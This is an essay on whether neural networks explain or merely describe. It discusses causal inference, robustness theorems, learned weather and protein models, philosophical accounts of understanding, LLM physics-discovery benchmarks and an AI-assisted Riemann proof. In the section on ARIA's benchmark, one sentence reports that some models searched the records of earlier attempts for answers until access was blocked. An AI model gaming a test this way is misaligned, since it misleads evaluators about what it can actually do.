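In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl says, "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." Pearl was impressed that curve fitting could solve so many problems, but he argued that no amount of it can answer a question such as what would happen if we banned cigarettes. He called this a mathematical fact, not an opinion.

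Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The first level covers what we can learn by watching, the second what would happen if we did something, and the third what would have happened if we had acted differently. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that the facts on one level almost never determine the facts on the next.

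Suppose a researcher records two quantities, X and Y, each always 0 or 1. In one world, a fair coin toss sets X, and Y copies X with probability 0.9. In another, X always equals the result of a hidden fair coin toss, Z, and Y copies Z with probability 0.9. In both worlds, X and Y are both 1 in 45% of cases, both 0 in 45%, and different in the other 10%. A network trained on either set of records will learn that Y is 1 with probability 0.9 when X is 1, and it will pass any held-out test.

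Now somebody sets X to 1 by hand. In the first world, Y copies X, so Y is 1 with probability 0.9. In the second, Y still copies the hidden coin, which lands on 1 half the time, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The network gives 0.9 in both worlds, which is wrong in the second. More records would not correct the error. Nor is the network extrapolating, since X was 1 in half of its training data. Adding Z as an input wouldn't help either, because Z equals X in every record.

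Bareinboim and colleagues describe a system as a set of equations, each of which calculates one variable from other variables and unobserved background factors. An intervention sets a variable by hand, replacing its equation with a constant. They proved that for every such system, another produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. One can build the second system by letting a single hidden factor produce all the correlations, as the coin Z does.

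A network can predict accurately and still lead to the wrong decision. In one example, patients who take a drug survive more often than patients who don't, by 43 percentage points. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did, because a hidden factor influences both who takes it and who survives. A network trained on these patients would correctly predict that those on the drug do better, but a doctor who prescribed it to everyone for that reason would cause more deaths than one who prescribed it to nobody.

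Scientists can still learn about causes from observations if they add assumptions that the observations don't supply. If they know that X comes before Y and that nothing hidden influences both, the coin records are enough to rule out the second world. The theorem shows that a better fit can't replace this knowledge.

Pearl later conceded, in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that the limit no longer holds for language models, because the text they learn from contains statements about causes. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by a firing squad would have lived if one rifleman had held his fire, and with some prompting it gave an excellent answer. He said a network trained on data from real firing squads could not understand the question. Most networks in science learn from measurements, so his original claim still applies to them.

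Some networks learn from the results of interventions. Pearl thinks this helps, but not enough to predict the effect of combining two interventions. For example, if each of two drugs alone raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70%, the two together might raise it to 90% or, if they interact badly, lower it to 30%.

### What a robust system must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that if a system performs well enough across a wide enough range of changes in conditions, it must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data. This holds however the system was built.

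Their proof shows how to recover the causal model from the system's choices. Suppose a system has to guess Y without seeing X. Somebody will set Y to 0 with probability q and will otherwise set X to 1, and the system is given q. If setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability p, then Y will be 1 with probability (1 − q) × p, and the best guess is 1 when this is above one half. In the first coin world p is 0.9, so a perfect system switches its guess to 0 once q passes 4/9. In the second world p is 0.5, so the system switches as soon as q rises above zero. We can therefore calculate p from the value of q at which the guess changes, without setting X ourselves.

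The theorem makes the strong assumption that the system chooses almost as well as possible after changes to any of the variables that matter, including ones it never observes, and after random mixtures of such changes. Richens and Everitt make the task easier by giving the system information about what has changed, so a system that does as well without this information must have learned at least as much. They also assume that the system's decision does not affect the outcome it is trying to get right, which is true of a weather forecast but not of a medical treatment. They expect the proof to work without this last assumption. If the system's choices are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links.

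This is consistent with Bareinboim and colleagues, because a system can learn a causal model only if its training data determine one. No training method could use the coin records alone to produce a system that copes with interventions on X in both worlds. Richens and Everitt point out that engineers who want a network to work under new conditions therefore often have to solve a causal discovery problem, whether they know it or not. More varied data can help. For instance, if a disease causes a symptom, a change in how common the disease is also changes how common the symptom is, so symptom records from a second hospital carry some information about which causes which, even without diagnoses.

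Richens and Everitt hope that scientists will extract causal models from capable systems, and so come to understand what they can already predict. This is somewhat circular, because confirming that a system copes with all these interventions means carrying out many of them, which reveals many of the causal effects directly. The proof guarantees only that someone could reconstruct the causal model by querying the system enough times. It doesn't show where in the network the model is, or that the network contains it in a form anyone could read. The theorem is more useful in reverse, because it implies that if a network has the causal relations badly wrong, some change in conditions will expose the error.

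### Equal scores and different behaviour

The usual tests may not reveal which networks have this problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only details such as the random starting values. The copies scored about equally well on held-out data, so those scores gave no reason to prefer one copy to another. But under new conditions, such as medical images from a camera type missing from the training data, some copies did noticeably better than others.

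Models that fit the data equally well can also predict different effects from the same intervention. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − γ, where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. A model with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 fits the early case counts as well as one with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, because both imply a growth rate of 0.2. Suppose a government halves contact between people, which halves β. The growth rate falls to −0.05 in the first model, so the epidemic shrinks, but only to 0.05 in the second, so it keeps growing. If a computer fits β and γ to the early counts from random starting values, the predicted effect of the policy depends on those values.

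### Made-up weather and record storms

Weather models that learn from data have a better chance than the coin network of predicting correctly under intervention. Such a model receives the state of the atmosphere, as temperatures, winds, pressures and humidities on a grid around the globe, and predicts the state some hours later. It learned from decades of weather in which nobody intervened, but its input describes so much of the atmosphere that a hidden factor is unlikely to drive both the present state and the next one. If the model has learned the right function, it should also predict correctly from a state that a researcher has made up.

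Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tried this with Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and added disturbances. When they heated a patch of the tropics, the winds nearby took on the pattern that theory predicts, and large waves spread towards the poles. When they added an area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic, it grew into a hurricane if it was strong enough to begin with. When they removed all the moisture from the air, no hurricane formed. They concluded that the model encodes realistic physics, and suggested using it to try out ideas before running physics-based models, which take more computation.

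These are good tests because the training data contained nothing like a world without humidity, but they are not conclusive. Real storms also weaken in dry air, and a network could have reached the same result by extrapolating that tendency. The same model, Pangu-Weather, failed a different test in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made extremely small changes to its starting conditions. In physics-based models such changes grow very fast at first, which is why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead, but in Pangu-Weather they did not. With larger changes, about the size of real measurement errors, the two kinds of model largely agreed.

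In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version of FourCastNet on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest categories. Both versions forecast everyday global weather about equally well, but the version trained without the strongest storms underestimated Category 5 storms, a dangerous error for a coastal city.

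The researchers also trained versions of the network after removing strong storms from only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. These versions had some success forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, so they had applied what they learned from storms elsewhere. Another network, GraphCast, forecast Dubai's April 2024 rainfall eight days ahead, although the storm brought about twice as much rain as any in the training data for that region. A later study by Sun and colleagues suggests that GraphCast could do this because its training data included similar or stronger storms in other parts of the world. The study found no evidence that the network had extrapolated from weaker storms.

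Hakim and Masanam's results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, because a network can learn how air responds to heat and pressure over the range of conditions it has seen, and apply this in new places and combinations, without learning a rule that holds above that range. A physics-based model uses the same equations for a Category 1 storm and a Category 5. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Science Advances* that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking extremes better than learned ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that between 2020 and 2024, Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turn sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

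Newer networks have improved on cyclones overall. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. Each produces a set of possible forecasts, whose spread indicates how uncertain the prediction is. The two in operational use beat the leading physics-based ensemble, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. But the intensities they predicted stayed close to those in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that they first trained on, even after further training on a different source. ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture the full strength of the most violent storms. A model that reproduces this underestimate is describing its data, although it describes them very well. The study didn't withhold strong storms from training, so it does not overturn the result from FourCastNet.

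Researchers already want to use models for storms that have never happened. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the simulated storm turned west towards the coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm was considerably more intense than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Emergency planners could use such storms to prepare, but only if they have reason to trust the model beyond the storms on record.

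### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts where the atoms end up from the sequence of amino acids. It gets much of its information from an alignment, which lists the sequences of related proteins from many species. Suppose one position in the chain is usually positively charged and another negatively charged, but in species where the first is negative, the second is positive. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, where their charges attract. A network can use this pattern to predict the shape without calculating any forces.

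AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape, but its output does not show how the protein reaches that shape or why it does so quickly. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible arrangements, yet many proteins fold in well under a second. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Carlos Outeiral and colleagues checked whether the intermediate steps of several predictors, including AlphaFold 2, resemble the stages of real folding. The steps contained some information about the folding route, but they predicted it less well than simple features such as chain length. Richens and Everitt use AlphaFold as an example of competence without understanding.

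That isn't a fault in AlphaFold, which was meant to predict the final shape. A fairer test is whether its predictions change correctly when somebody changes the protein.

### Altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3 and similar networks also predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, will attach to a protein. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within two ångströms of its true position in 80.5% of cases on a standard benchmark, and in 93.2% when its input included the location of the binding pocket. A common physics-based program given the pocket's location does so in about 60% of cases.

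Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such accuracy comes from chemistry. They used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the protein's binding pocket hold it in place. In three separate tests, the researchers replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. The first test used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything ATP binds to. The second used phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky, oily rings. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

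They ran the predictors AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With glycine, all four left ATP where it had been. With phenylalanine, two still put ATP entirely inside the pocket, and the other two shifted it only partly. Several of the phenylalanine predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The dissimilar amino acids made little difference to where the predictors placed ATP. The researchers then repeated the three alterations with AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. For more than half of the complexes it had predicted correctly, the prediction stayed the same whichever alteration they made.

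For comparison, Masters and colleagues simulated the forces between the atoms. ATP stayed in the original pocket 61% of the time. It never stayed when the pocket's amino acids were replaced with phenylalanine or dissimilar ones, but it stayed 42% of the time when they were replaced with glycine, because it could still bind to the protein's backbone. The glycine results are therefore the weakest evidence against the predictors, even though they look like the most striking failure.

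The simulations also change how one should read a test on glucose. Masters and colleagues attached methyl groups to the sugar one by one, which makes it bulkier and removes the bonds that hold it in its pocket. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which they count as the expected response. But in their simulation, glucose with one methyl group was still in the pocket 81% of the time, and only with two did this drop to 6%. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually, which may be closer to the chemistry than Chai-1's sudden jump.

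Another reason for caution is that these predictors learned from structures in which a molecule had attached to a protein, and they always have to put the molecule somewhere. If it wouldn't attach at all, the old pocket may be as good an answer as any. But this doesn't justify the overlapping atoms or the cases in which a predictor was highly confident. It also doesn't explain why two of the predictors hardly moved ATP when the researchers replaced its negative charge with a positive one, which the pocket should have repelled.

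Masters and colleagues suggest that the network's prediction doesn't change because most of its input stays the same. Altering 11 of a protein's several hundred amino acids probably doesn't change the list of related proteins that a search returns, and that list makes up most of what the network receives.

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found a similar insensitivity to mutations in whole proteins. They altered 200 proteins, choosing the replacements that should do the most damage. Even with 40% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. Its predictions also barely changed with mutations in 15 proteins that experiments have shown can switch folds. The predictions of ESMFold, which doesn't use alignments, changed much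 more, which fits the explanation Masters and colleagues offer. It is unknown whether ESMFold's new predictions were right, because Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with the same network's prediction for the unaltered protein, not with an experiment.

Feldman and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold 3 relies on memorized structures, but their results don't fit this neatly, because it was just as unresponsive for proteins with no close relative in its training data. The bias may come from which proteins exist in nature. Two natural proteins that share 60% of their amino acids almost always have the same fold, but evolution has removed most of the variants whose folds collapsed. A network trained on the survivors would treat large changes as harmless, just as the pneumonia model treated asthma as harmless, because both learned from data that someone or something had already acted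 on.

### Newer protein models

Later models are more accurate, but several have the same difficulty. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company related to Google DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its system IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard benchmark of unfamiliar complexes. That is a large advance in range, but the benchmark uses complexes that exist, so success on it would not show how the system responds to a binding pocket that someone has disrupted. Outside researchers have tested other models. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that their accuracy correlates strongly with similarity to the training data. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 are about equally limited in predicting how far a single mutation deforms a protein, particularly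 when the mutation is very disruptive.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, estimated how often Boltz-2 would produce rare structures, using a method from molecular simulation because a single run produces only one structure. One test used the protein p38α, which has two pockets. Given one drug-like molecule, Boltz-2 put it in the main pocket 99.97% of the time. When Hasyim added a second molecule that also binds in the main pocket, Boltz-2 put the first in the other pocket 99.99% of the time, which matches experiments. This is the right response to an intervention, but the training data included structures showing both molecules in those pockets.

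Boltz-2 did much worse on chignolin, a designed protein of only ten amino acids. In experiments, chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time, but Boltz-2 predicted 0.0025%, which is 18,000 times too low. It got the shape right and, in Hasyim's judgement, the general course of unfolding roughly right, but it greatly overestimated how stable the folded protein is. A biochemist who wants to explain folding needs to know the balance between the protein's folded and unfolded states, because it shows the strength of the forces that hold the protein together.

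### Whether success would amount to an explanation

If a future network passed all these tests, someone who thinks networks only describe could reply that it had just described more. That reply has some merit when the new conditions occur naturally. Balmer's formula also held for spectral lines outside its data, and GraphCast forecast the Dubai storm because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

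Success under interventions is harder to dismiss. If a network gives 0.9 in the first coin world and 0.5 in the second when somebody sets X to 1, it contains information that no record of observations contains. A table of experimental results could contain the same information, and it would support the same kind of shallow explanation as the network that predicted recovery from the doses of two drugs.

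Even a table of results from every possible experiment would leave some "why" questions open. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two worlds in which half of all patients survive, with or without a treatment. In the first, a hidden trait decides whether each patient lives, and the treatment does nothing. In the second, the treatment saves patients with the trait and kills those without it, while untreated patients live only if they lack it. Half of patients have the trait in both worlds, so a randomized trial gives the same result in each. If a treated patient dies, the treatment killed them in the second world, but in the first they would have died anyway. A network could correctly predict the survival rate under every treatment policy without showing which of these had happened. The causal model that Richens and Everitt recover from a perfectly robust system would not show it either. To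 find out, doctors would have to discover the trait and learn how it interacts with the treatment, which is the sort of mechanism Craver asks for.

Most scientific questions are less demanding than the family's. A meteorologist who wants to know whether unusual heating over the tropical Pacific caused a cold spell in Europe could run Pangu-Weather with the heating and again without it. If the cold spell disappeared in the second run, that would be evidence for an explanation of the kind Woodward describes. The meteorologist would have reason to trust the result because Hakim and Masanam found that the network responds to tropical heating as theory predicts, but would still need the theory to learn why tropical heating sends out waves.

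## Whether an explanation must be one that people can grasp

Suppose a network correctly predicted the result of any intervention, and its internal steps matched the real mechanism, but nobody could understand it. Philosophers disagree about whether it would still lack something as an explanation. Some think an explanation only has to capture what depends on what in the world, while others think people must also be able to reason with it.

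### Facts that explain and theories that people can use

Wesley Salmon thought that to explain an event is to show how it fits into the pattern of causes that produced it, and that this pattern exists whether or not anyone knows about it. Craver takes a similar view and applies the word "explanation" to the causes themselves. When we say that ice explains a car crash, we mean the ice on the road, not a sentence about ice. A text or model explains in a secondary sense if it represents the relevant causes correctly.

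Chirimuuta's standard of intelligibility, that scientists can tell roughly what follows from a theory, comes from Henk de Regt. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. In the kinetic theory of gases, one of his examples, heating a gas in a sealed container makes its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Intelligibility also depends on who is using the theory. Christiaan Huygens could not accept Newton's gravity because it acted across empty space, but later physicists got used to it and reasoned with it easily.

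A network might correctly predict the pressure of a gas whatever anyone does to the gas. It might also contain quantities that match the speeds and collisions of the molecules, but in a form too scrambled for people to read. Craver would have no reason to fault the network for being unreadable, because the collisions explain the pressure and the network represents them correctly. De Regt would say that the network doesn't give scientists an understanding of the pressure, since they can only enter numbers and read off the answer. In 2005 he and Dennis Dieks compared such a case to an oracle whose predictions always come true, though scientists would still want to know how it made them.

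Practice with the network would help only a little. Someone who ran it a few thousand times would notice that halving the volume doubles the pressure, and could then make rough predictions without it. But they would have learned Boyle's law, which describes the gas, and nothing about molecules.

A theory can also be easy to reason with but false, as Anaximander's wheel of fire was, and Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists may feel they understand more than they do. De Regt therefore also requires a theory to fit the evidence. Salmon and Craver avoid this problem, but if nobody can use an explanation, it won't help anyone choose the next experiment or find a mistake. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", since Craver accepts that scientists want accounts they can follow, and de Regt accepts that the behaviour of molecules doesn't depend on whether anyone understands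 them. Sullivan's claim that people can gain understanding from an opaque network is about people, so it has to meet some version of de Regt's condition as well as Craver's.

### A definition of understanding for machines

Perhaps the network itself could understand the gas. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (April 2026), the philosopher David Freeborn proposed a definition of understanding that allows for this. A system understands a property of something if it meets four conditions. It must contain a model good enough to predict the property, and the model must track the property without memorizing examples. Fixed conventions, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, must connect the model's quantities to the thing. The system must also be able to derive its predictions from the model without outside help.

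The clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a dial with 113 marks, numbered 0 to 112. Moving 5 marks on from 110, for instance, leads to 2. Freeborn trained the network on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon added nearly all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorized a list. After much more training, its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose sharply to almost 100%. By then, its answer depended mainly on where the sum falls on the dial. Neel Nanda and colleagues had analyzed a very similar network and found that it represents each number as a rotation and adds by combining rotations.

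Freeborn concludes that networks often understand, but that their understanding is usually "fractured". It falls short of the scientific ideal because it is symbolically misaligned, not explicitly reductive, and only weakly unifying.

Symbolic misalignment means that the network calculates with quantities other than the natural variables of its subject. Freeborn describes a network fitted to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which draws one curve for the planet's longitude over time and another for its latitude. It reproduces the loops that Mars makes in the sky, but nothing in it represents the shape of the orbit. In another version, Freeborn made the network express its predictions through an ellipse, so it did not discover that the orbit is one. This version gave an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse is from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093.

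A model is reductive if it derives a property from something more basic, as Newton derived Kepler's ellipses from a law of force. Training does little to make a network reductive, because the network can fit the orbit of Mars just as well without using a law of force.

Freeborn uses Ioannis Votsis's test for unification, which is whether evidence for one part of a theory also supports the others. If Newton's theory is right about the Moon, we can be more confident in what it implies about cannonballs. In a patchwork, each piece is supported only by its own data. One study found that language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, so a correct answer with small numbers was weak evidence that they would get large ones right.

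Freeborn argues that patchworks are common because training does little to reorganize a network once its errors are small. In the addition experiment, a penalty on large weights pushed the network to reorganize, and without that penalty such networks go on memorizing. Faced with the same problem, Posner and colleagues think designers must encourage networks to form reusable mechanisms during training, because nobody can extract a mechanism that never formed.

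### How much the definition shows

The charge of misalignment confuses a failure to match the researchers' concepts with a failure to match the subject being modelled. The researchers who first examined a network trained on Othello moves looked for a representation of each disc as black or white, but the network represents each disc as "mine" or "theirs". Its categories arguably suit the game better, because a legal move must trap the opponent's discs, whichever colour they are. Craver would object only to a mismatch with the game, and the network's mismatch was with the researchers' vocabulary. De Regt would object to that mismatch, but the researchers removed it by learning to describe the board as the network does.

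The definition is also easy to meet. Freeborn fitted a network to the values of a formula at 262,144 points in and around a doughnut-shaped surface. The surface implied by the network's output had exactly one hole, and Freeborn counts this as understanding that the doughnut has one hole. But the network only outputs a number for each point. A separate program, written by people, reconstructs the surface and counts the holes, and the paper is inconsistent about whether this program is part of the system. The program would give the same answer if it were run on a plain table of the same values. Freeborn can reply that the network, unlike the table, compresses the values into only 4,481 parameters, but this difference seems to have little to do with grasping what a hole is.

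Freeborn's definition of understanding also leaves out causes, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in explanation. A network that calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows could meet all four conditions. So a network can understand in Freeborn's sense without explaining anything on Woodward's account. Freeborn accepts this limit and leaves causal understanding for later work.

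The claim that understanding is usually fractured is plausible, but two of Freeborn's four examples, the dial and Othello, ended with well-organized models. Freeborn admits that much human understanding is a patchwork, but a physicist can also write down Newton's laws for others to check, which a network fitted to the paths of balls can't do.

### When the output is a theory

Computer programs have stated laws for decades. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes BACON, a system from the 1980s that looked for ratios and products of measured quantities that stay constant, as T²/a³ does for the planets. Language models are fitted networks too, but they can do more than BACON could. They can propose a hypothesis in words, design an experiment to test it, and write the resulting theory as equations.

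The claim that a model's parameters explain a phenomenon is therefore different from the claim that a theory the model has written explains it. All the doubts about unreadable networks apply to the first claim. Scientists can judge the second without reading the parameters, just as they accepted Newton's theory of gravity without examining his brain. They can check whether the theory follows from its premises, agrees with experiments and identifies the right causes. If it is clearly written, it may also be intelligible in de Regt's sense.

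A language model can write out a theory well without using it to make predictions. The models that Vafa and colleagues tested could state Newton's law but did not apply it. A model may also have learned the theory from its training data rather than discovered it. Several teams have therefore tested language models in simulated worlds whose laws differ from ours.

### Laws that no model could have read

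Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 such worlds for *DiscoverPhysics*, with features like hidden particles or a force that periodically reverses. They report that on NewtonBench, a 2025 test that altered textbook laws, the best models solved only about 30% of the complex tasks, and about half as many when the measurements were slightly noisy. In *DiscoverPhysics*, a language model places particles, observes how they move, and submits both a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. Another language model marks the explanation using criteria that people wrote.

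GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave the best explanations. Their explanation scores were very close, 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ranking alone is weak evidence of a difference. The difference was clearer when the models ran further experiments. After four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not, while both improved steadily for Claude Opus 4.7. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the law's numbers. Given five attempts at each world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed on both prediction and explanation in half the worlds.

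*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research-funding agency ARIA, describes five more worlds with about five rules each. GPT-5.5 found every rule of an invented chemistry, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three rules in the worlds for ecology, physics and genetics. In early runs, some models searched the records of previous attempts for answers, so ARIA blocked their access to those records.

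In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put each model in a simulated room with balls and boxes, where one law of physics was usually different from the real one. They did not tell the models that there was a law to find. In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide, since swapping would leave both red and flipping would turn both blue. They stayed red, so it concluded that balls swap colours.

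Yang and colleagues graded each report on whether the law was right and whether the experiments supported everything in the report. GPT-6 Astra passed on both counts in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but it never supported its report well enough to pass. A single unsupported claim was enough to fail a report, and the judge was another GPT model. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to look for a law and gave it a clue, its score rose to 28.6%, so some of the difficulty was in noticing that there was anything to explain.

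The models did better in a larger test in *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), which used 80 randomly generated systems, including chemical reactions and competing species. The models were told what they could measure, but not how many hidden quantities were involved. They chose experiments within a limited budget, then submitted a theory as a short program. A theory passed if it predicted well under new conditions, including interventions and much longer runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. On the 64 systems without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while nine conventional methods, including equation searches and neural networks fitted to the data, solved 14 between them. The conventional methods could not choose experiments, but they received the ones GPT-6 Astra had chosen.

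Of the 230 programs that passed, 224 used different terms from the program that had generated the data. Many of these differences may be harmless, since different formulas can describe the same behaviour, but 25 of the programs had the wrong number of hidden quantities. In one system, two populations each lived on a hidden resource that the other population used up. GPT-6 Astra's program predicted this system accurately enough to pass but was wrong about which population used up which resource. An ecologist could read this program, reason with it and correctly predict the effects of many interventions. Craver would still reject it as an account of the mechanism, so a program that people can understand may still be wrong about the causes.

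Stating a theory did make it easier to reuse. Ji and colleagues gave models a new system that shared one mechanism with an earlier one. Models that had a correct program for the earlier system solved the new one in 15 of 42 attempts, while models that lacked a correct program solved it in 5 of 64. When the new system did not share the mechanism, having a correct program made little difference (2 of 42 against 1 of 64). This is a modest case of the unification that Freeborn finds missing from most networks.

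These tests don't show whether a language model could come up with a really new concept. In *Unsatz*, for example, the models wrote their theories in the same small programming language that the researchers had used to generate the systems.

### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists could then judge its theory as they judged Einstein's.

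According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Tom Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, and that the hard part is coming up with those assumptions. He points out that AI models usually learn by correcting their errors, and Newton's theory had given physicists hardly any errors to correct.

There was one well-known error. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. But this supports Zahavy's argument more than it weakens it. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that the discrepancy would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. A system that only tried to reduce its errors could easily have made the same repair, which fixes Mercury and leads nowhere near Einstein's theory. (Astronomers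 soon rejected it because it gave the wrong motion for the Moon.)

Choosing 1911 makes the test somewhat easier, because by then Einstein had already published one of his main assumptions, that someone in a small closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. That year he used it to calculate that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. General relativity gives about 1.75. A system that derived 1.75 would therefore have gone beyond Einstein's 1911 paper, which it might only be repeating if it answered 0.83.

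In a small experiment of this kind, a language model trained on old texts was given the observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. It sometimes replied that "light is made up of definite quantities of energy", which is close to what Einstein proposed in 1905, but it showed no real understanding of the new theories. The result is weak evidence of what a larger system could do, but even a larger system would be limited because much less text exists from before 1911 than today's models learn from.

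### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematics provides a purer case, because a proof can be certainly correct even if people can't understand why the result is true. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis.

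Mathematicians can use the result without reading the proof. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below a large number x is off by less than √x·log x/(8π). For x = 10⁴⁰, the formula gives about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes, with an error below 3.7 × 10²⁰. Once the hypothesis is proved, mathematicians therefore know that the first 17 or so digits are right.

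But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge released no readable paper, and reading the proof's code at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore 2026) reports that a version in ordinary language would run to 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge wrote of the work, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

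The proof resembles the complete trace of the network that sorts mammograms, which Erasmus and colleagues regard as an explanation however long it is. Both are valid deductions that nobody can grasp. But a line of Lean has a definite meaning, which a single weight usually lacks, so mathematicians are more likely to find the main ideas in the proof than in a list of parameters.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By this standard, Alpöge and Claude have not produced one. Mathematicians want this understanding and insight and don't have them, but that is a poor reason to withhold the word "proof". If a proof had to give insight, whether a theorem was proved would depend on who was reading, and mathematicians would have to call a hypothesis unproved even though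 they can safely build on it.

The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for digesting it, until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof". If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, a second, shorter proof would add almost nothing to the case that it is true, but it might show mathematicians which properties of the zeta function matter, and so which other functions behave in the same way.
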